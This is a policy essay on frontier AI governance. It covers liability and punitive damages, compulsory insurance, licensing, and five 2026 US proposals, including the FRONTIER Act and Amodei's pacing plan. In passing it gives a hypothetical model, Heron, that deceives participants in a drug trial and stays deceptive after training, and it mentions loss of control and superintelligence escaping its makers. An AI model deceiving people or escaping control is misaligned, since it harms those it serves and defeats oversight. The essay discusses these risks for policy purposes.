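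Nobody knows how to tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.02% chance, yet the award would differ tenfold. Weil replies that a licensing agency has to make the same kind of estimate before an accident has revealed anything. That is a good reply about knowledge, but an agency only has to decide whether the risk is too high, which doesn't require an exact probability, while a jury would have to turn its estimate into dollars.

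Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, Northfield could train Heron never to deceive anyone in a drug trial without changing whatever made it deceptive. Weil replied that punitive damages should depend heavily on whether the best ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about that for years, but without such a condition the awards might make developers look safer than they are.

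### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. The $10 billion company in the earlier example wouldn't buy enough voluntarily, because full cover would cost at least $100 million a year and its own expected loss without insurance is only $10 million. If the law required full cover, an insurer that could verify the $20 million precaution might cut the premium to $50 million. The company would then save $30 million a year, after paying for the precaution.

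Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894 fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, because they had to pay when buildings burned down. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. An AI insurer could hire experts to examine Heron and refuse to renew Northfield's policy until the company fixed any problem they found. Unlike an evaluator hired by Northfield, the insurer would lose money if it was too lenient.

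Insurance can't replace liability, because an insurer pays only for harm that its customer would otherwise have to pay for. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticized a draft California report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

The AI insurance now on sale covers fairly small losses. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Some cyber insurers cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. An ordinary business policy may therefore not pay when a chatbot causes an injury.

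Weil argues that insurers can price new risks without decades of data, as they did with satellites and nuclear reactors. But the loss on a satellite is limited to its value, and an insurer that charges too little for one launch can charge more for the next. An insurer that charges too little to cover a pandemic might not survive the first one. Weil acknowledges that for the most extreme risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the insurer would go bankrupt too.

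Nuclear liability law offers a partial solution. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy insurance and limits their liability. After an accident at one reactor, the operators of all licensed reactors can be required to contribute. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI disasters. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit, nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, and insurance would be compulsory. Trout doesn't regard this as a substitute for regulation.

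Weil dislikes the limit because the public would bear the rest of the loss. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to do that for very capable AI, so its developers should bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurers. He does support making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe. This would make more money available to pay each judgment and give Anthropic a reason to care about OpenAI's precautions. The government could also pay for losses above a certain amount, as it does for terrorism. That would compensate victims, but it would reduce the danger only if developers paid fees that reflected the risk each of them created.

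No arrangement of this kind covers human extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that precautions against insurable disasters may still help prevent uninsurable ones if the two kinds have similar causes. For example, better containment during tests would prevent an expensive break-in and might also prevent a permanent loss of control.

Compulsory insurance can also work like licensing. If Northfield can't release Heron without a policy, and no insurer will sell it one, private companies have in effect refused permission. Weil calls the idea a hybrid of liability and regulation. Its advantage over a government license is that Northfield could try another insurer after a refusal, but this is also a weakness if one of the insurers misjudges the risk.

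### When do liability and licensing work together?

Supporters of liability and supporters of permission in advance disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil would rely mainly on liability, but accepts that open-weight models and theft by foreign governments may need direct rules.

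Shavell's model shows why combining regulation with liability often works better than using either alone. In a numerical example, parties could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best rule without liability required each to spend $86.12 on care. When liability was added, and parties had $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best requirement fell to $70 because the threat of lawsuits led most of them to spend more than the rule required. With $60,000 of assets and a 50% chance of being sued, liability added nothing, and the best requirement returned to $86.12.

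For frontier AI, this argument favors strict license conditions for harms that no company could pay for, such as a pandemic, and few or none for harms that courts handle well. An agency reviewing Heron would not need to check how it responds to every kind of lonely teenager if Northfield expected to pay for the harm Heron caused. This would keep the license shorter and cheaper. Liability would also protect people from models below the licensing threshold.

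Licensing can correct a serious fault in liability too. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating dangers, since an internal report about a risk can become evidence against the company. A duty to report risks has the same problem. If Northfield must run the tests to get a license, it can't avoid looking for dangers. For this reason Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law at length, still considers regulation in advance urgent.

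### Should a license block lawsuits?

A developer might reasonably object if a decision passed a demanding review and a jury later called it careless. Shavell writes that meeting a regulator's requirements generally doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that it sometimes should, because the fear of lawsuits can discourage innovations that benefit society more than the innovator. They would block lawsuits entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others.

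Under American law, federal approval of a medical product protects its maker from some lawsuits but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a medical device's full premarket approval blocked many state lawsuits over its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved the label.

The drug rule suits frontier AI better. An agency can't examine every use of a general-purpose model, and its tests miss things. In the earlier example, the precaution saves the trillion-dollar company $50 million. With a complete shield from liability, it would save the company nothing, so the company would take it only if the agency had thought to require it. Weil makes the same criticism of California's SB 813, a failed bill that would have let certified developers earn protection from tort lawsuits. Connecticut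 has chosen a weaker version for a pilot program, in which certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it.

A frontier license could work similarly. If Northfield had disclosed a danger and the agency had examined it and accepted the remaining risk, the license could count as strong evidence of reasonable care and rule out punitive damages. It should give no protection for anything Northfield hid, for breaking the license conditions or for dangers the agency never assessed. Northfield would then have a reason to disclose more than the agency asked for, because each danger it disclosed could reduce the damages it might later owe.

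## How do current proposals choose between conflicting goals?

Congress faces harder choices than how a frontier AI law should treat lawsuits. A law that makes American models safer may let Chinese developers catch up, and a single national rule may stop a state from fixing a weakness that Congress overlooked. By December 2026, none of at least five serious proposals had become law. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), but a bill would still need President Trump's signature. In September Trump called the issue a "hoax" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

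### The five proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), duties depend mainly on a company's size:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.
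- A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an independent verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

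The Commerce Department would license the verifiers rather than the models. At least every six months, a verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time. This would give it a stronger position than Transluce has at OpenAI. But the developer would still hire the verifier, as Gujarat's plants hired their auditors. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct.

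The sponsors' best argument for the FRONTIER Act is that it could pass. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam calls the bill "not perfect" but wants something that can become law. Another cosponsor, Scott Franklin, stresses that it spares start-ups. Most of the criticism concerns how the bill would affect state laws.

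Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A developer could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The bill would cover dangers nobody had thought to list and let the government act before anyone was hurt. But as of mid-September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the tests.

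Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have moved away from the license they proposed in 2023. Their current bill (S. 2938), introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part in the testing before releasing a model, but the bill sets no standard that the model must meet. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the senators wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley told Roll Call that he wanted more process around testing that the administration already does informally. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department, where the testing would be "out in the open" and not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

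Dario Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a developer might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block a training run, which Parekh calls "something close to a license to train".

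Some of Amodei's critics want stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposals but thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are "still woefully inadequate" and that the company encourages others to race. Anthropic has begun to accept some delay voluntarily. It uses a 14-day version of the wait, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it has delayed its next model by six weeks.

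Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. Their bill, introduced in September, would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026). If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, no test or audit can make it safe to build, and a ban is the only one of the five proposals that fully accounts for this possibility. As the article's title suggests, the main domestic objection is that the ban would cover systems people already use.

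Sponsors might dispute the last two columns of this table:

| Proposal | Instrument | Who is covered | Power to refuse | State law | Goal put first | Goal that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits, licensed verifiers | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones | Only in an emergency | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | One national rule | State freedom |
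| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block | Developers of the most advanced models | Yes, with appeal to a court | Overrides state AI laws | Preventing catastrophes | State freedom, some speed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Federal testing | Developers of advanced models | Only for a developer that won't take part | No override | Official knowledge of the risks | Some speed and secrecy |
| Amodei's plan | Tests, evaluators, waiting periods | Frontier developers | Yes, for training and release | States can go further | Safety | Some of the lead over China |
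| Sanders-Casar | Ban and pause | Anyone building the banned systems | Total | No override reported | Safety | The lead, and the benefits of better AI |

### Safety and the lead over China

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". American law can't bind Chinese developers, so any delay it imposes on American ones could let the Chinese gain ground. Amodei uses the same reasoning against a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

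A waiting period costs less than its length, because engineers can keep working with the older model. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the wait lasts w days. The company does w days of work at the old speed, which the new model would have done in w/s days. The delay is therefore:

w × (1 − 1/s)

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
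|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 40 days | 60 days |

If American developers were six months ahead and built two much stronger models a year, each speeding up research 1.5 times, 90-day waits would set them back about two months a year. The lead would last about three years if Chinese developers kept up their own pace. It would last longer if Chinese progress depended on copying American models, since the copies would come later too.

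The more a model speeds up research, the more progress is lost during the wait. But the wait also becomes more valuable, because a hidden flaw in the model could do more damage to its successors.

Whether to accept the delay depends on what the country does with the lead. Let r be the chance of a disaster if American developers build the most powerful systems first at full speed, r′ the lower chance if they take more time, and b the chance if China builds them first. "Disaster" here includes an authoritarian government using AI to dominate other countries. If American developers would certainly come first at full speed, and the delay gives China a chance k of overtaking them, the delay reduces the total risk when:

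k < (r − r′)/(b − r′)

If r is 10%, r′ is 6% and b is 15%, the delay is worth it as long as China's chance of overtaking is below 44%. That limit falls to 9% if the extra time helps less and r′ is 9.5%, or if r′ stays at 6% but a Chinese victory would be much worse, with b at 50%.

Nobody knows these numbers, but the formula shows where the two sides disagree. Johnson and Sacks think American companies can manage the danger themselves, so r − r′ is small. Supporters of a ban think superintelligence would escape its makers in either country, so b is hardly larger than r and coming first is worth little. Amodei thinks careful developers can make AI much safer and a Chinese victory would be very bad, which implies a delay of months. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely.

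Some safety measures don't involve this conflict. If Northfield protects Heron's weights from thieves, it reduces the risk of misuse and also keeps the model from Chinese competitors. An agreement between the United States and China would also help, because a delay that binds both countries leaves the gap between them unchanged. The White House has taken a small step toward one by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

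### One national rule or stricter states?

Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Northfield can't easily train a different version of Heron for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone. A hospital in Texas might wait for a model because of a law that only Californians voted for. Forms and deadlines that differ by state also burden small companies more than large ones.

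So far the patchwork of state laws consists of only three, in California, New York and Illinois, and they are broadly similar. States have also been quicker than Congress to correct their mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in California's reporting rules in July, and by December a legislator had introduced a bill to close it. If federal law had already overridden those rules, Californians would have had to wait for Congress to act.

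Obernolte and Trahan first proposed preemption in June, in a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the overridden laws could include all three states' frontier laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor under state legislation "into a federal ceiling".

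The July bill changed both the scope and the duration:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules overridden | Those specifically regulating model development | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | After three years | Never |
| What states could still regulate | Use and deployment | Use, protection of children, state purchasing, and anything under general laws |

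Some coverage in September still reported the three-year limit, but the July text has none. The narrower scope is a real concession, since California could probably keep its law requiring summaries of training data, which the June draft would have overridden, and its lawsuit against OpenAI rests on general laws that the bill doesn't affect. But a state couldn't create its own license for frontier models, because the bill also covers any "approval" tied to reducing catastrophic risk.

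The federal rule would be better than California's in one respect, because developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack. A uniform rule can therefore raise the standard everywhere when it passes but still do harm later by preventing states from improving on it.

The preemption clause would also create two immediate gaps. It protects every AI developer from state rules on these subjects, but the federal duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, so neither a state nor the federal government could require an incident report about them under these laws. The clause also has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, so California's requirement could end months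 before the federal one replaced it.

A court might avoid some of this by reading the bill's ban on "new" state obligations to cover only those adopted after it passes. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three existing state laws as targets, which suggests a broader reading.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but would accept federal preemption on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety. The FRONTIER Act does almost the reverse, overriding states on catastrophic risk and leaving child protection to them. There is some logic to this, since a pandemic would cross state lines, but that is a reason for a national minimum. It justifies a maximum only where one state's strict rules heavily burden everyone else, and a duty to report accidents does not do that.

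### Ranking the goals

One way to handle a conflict between goals is to decide in advance which takes priority. Trahan instead promises that her bill will protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". That would be the best outcome, but the promise gives officials no guidance for cases where a precaution does slow innovation.

The bill requires a verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $50 billion, and the danger is a pandemic costing $16 trillion, the estimate for COVID-19 in the United States. The model passes if its chance of causing such a pandemic is below about 0.3%. Two honest verifiers could easily put that chance at 0.1% and 1%, and so reach opposite conclusions. Benefits are also easier to estimate than disasters,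 so the test may favor release in practice.

A failed test wouldn't necessarily stop Heron either. The verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to explain its response and publish a redacted report. The department could suspend the model only if the risk was also imminent. A model could therefore stay on the market even after a government-licensed verifier found that it would do more expected harm than good.

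The Sanders-Casar ban ranks safety above everything else, which makes it much easier to apply. But a strict ranking means giving up any amount of the lower goal for the smallest gain in the higher one. That makes sense when the danger is extinction, but it is a poor fit when the "precursor" is a useful system with modest risks. Amodei's plan is a compromise that puts safety first until a model's safeguards match its abilities, then lets the developer compete freely. It would be the most sensible ranking of the three if anyone could measure whether safeguards match abilities.

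### One instrument for each goal

In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), the economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. If a government has two targets and uses its only instrument to meet the first, it will meet the second only by chance.

Suppose the government wants to raise safety by 9 points without losing any of the lead over China. Each month of delay adds 4 points of safety and costs a month of lead. Each unit of tighter chip export controls adds 1 point of safety and 2 months of lead. If d is the delay in months and c is the amount of chip controls, the government needs:

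4d + c = 9

2c − d = 0

The solution is a two-month delay and one unit of controls. With delay alone, the government would need 2.25 months to reach the same safety, and the lead would shrink by the full 2.25 months. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is general. Adding controls helps because they affect safety and the lead in a different proportion than delay does, so adding another form of delay would not help, however well designed.

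Amodei's plan follows this approach most closely. It uses waiting periods and tests for safety, chip controls to stay ahead of China, and lawsuits for compensation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also asks Congress to pass three other bills, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, to help restrain China. Export controls have limits, because China can smuggle chips or learn to make better ones. They would also reduce sales for Nvidia, whose chief executive has opposed Amodei on China all year. If Congress wants to protect those sales too, it has another target and needs another instrument.

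The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations is supposed to both identify dangerous models and spare small developers. The bill's revenue and spending tests already largely protect small developers, so the department could lower the threshold as training became more efficient without burdening them much. But the bill only lets the department raise it. At the central estimate of sixfold yearly gains in training efficiency, the law would miss increasingly capable models each year.

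Tinbergen's rule doesn't help with goals that contradict each other, such as giving companies one rule for the whole country and letting each state set a stricter one. Congress can still consider what each side wants. Developers mostly complain about the burden of dealing with many governments, and states want the power to demand more safety. Congress could require every state to accept the same report form, filed through one national office, and let states add duties of their own. Developers would still bear some of the burden, but much less than they fear.

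### Duties that rise with capability

Strict rules do less damage to competition if they apply only to the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act has tiers of increasingly strict duties, but it assigns developers to them by spending and revenue. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier whatever its model could do, because the higher tiers require both. The Act would let it use a dangerous model internally without a safety framework or an audit.

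Amodei considered a cap on the computing used for research, but now prefers to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching protection. Parekh notes that this approach rewards developers for making models safer, whereas a cap on computing would only slow developers down. OpenAI's leaders published a similar idea on the same day. Their shared limits would rise as safeguards improved, but the government would have no role in enforcing them. A company that expected to lose customers by obeying such a limit would have a strong reason to decide that its safeguards were good enough.

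Someone also has to settle disputes over capability thresholds. Under Amodei's plan, the outcome of a disagreement like the one over Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research could determine whether a company had to wait 90 days. The law would therefore need to specify who makes the final decision and how quickly.

### Expiry dates

If preemption expires after three years, companies that like it must persuade Congress to renew it, whereas if it is permanent, states that dislike it must seek repeal from a Congress that has been slow to pass any AI framework. The June draft was better on this point, even though it overrode more laws.

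Three years is still a long time in AI, but a shorter period would give developers less certainty, and they could reasonably object to preparing for state laws that might not return. Congress could instead preempt state rules only once the federal duties took effect, and restore them if the Commerce Department missed a deadline for writing or updating its regulations.

### Powers that start on a trigger

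The FRONTIER Act avoids making every developer wait by reserving suspension for models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary of commerce can initially suspend such a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The secretary must show evidence at a hearing if the developer asks for one, tell Congress within three days and publish any final order. Violations could cost $10 million a day. These rules are much better than the 90-minute deadline and unexplained letter that Anthropic received in June. But except for constitutional claims, no court could review the first order until a final one replaced it, so the 18-day withdrawal of Fable could have begun and ended without a judge reviewing it.

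A trigger works only if officials can tell when it has been met. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, which barely clarifies the term, and the secretary might wait until the evidence was overwhelming. A verifier who found an imminent danger would have to refer it within 72 hours, so the warning wouldn't depend entirely on the developer. But no order could recall published weights. A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, but it has the same limit.

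Amodei's plan would let the government act before a danger was imminent, and he wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Acting early would suit dangers that arrive without warning, but it would interrupt developers far more often than waiting would.

The FRONTIER Act also tries to stop officials from bypassing its safeguards. No part of the government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. But officials could still give a different reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models, and a future secretary could argue that a restriction on those grounds was ordinary export control. To close that gap, Congress would have to apply the same hearing and deadlines to any order that takes a frontier model off the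 market, whatever the stated reason.
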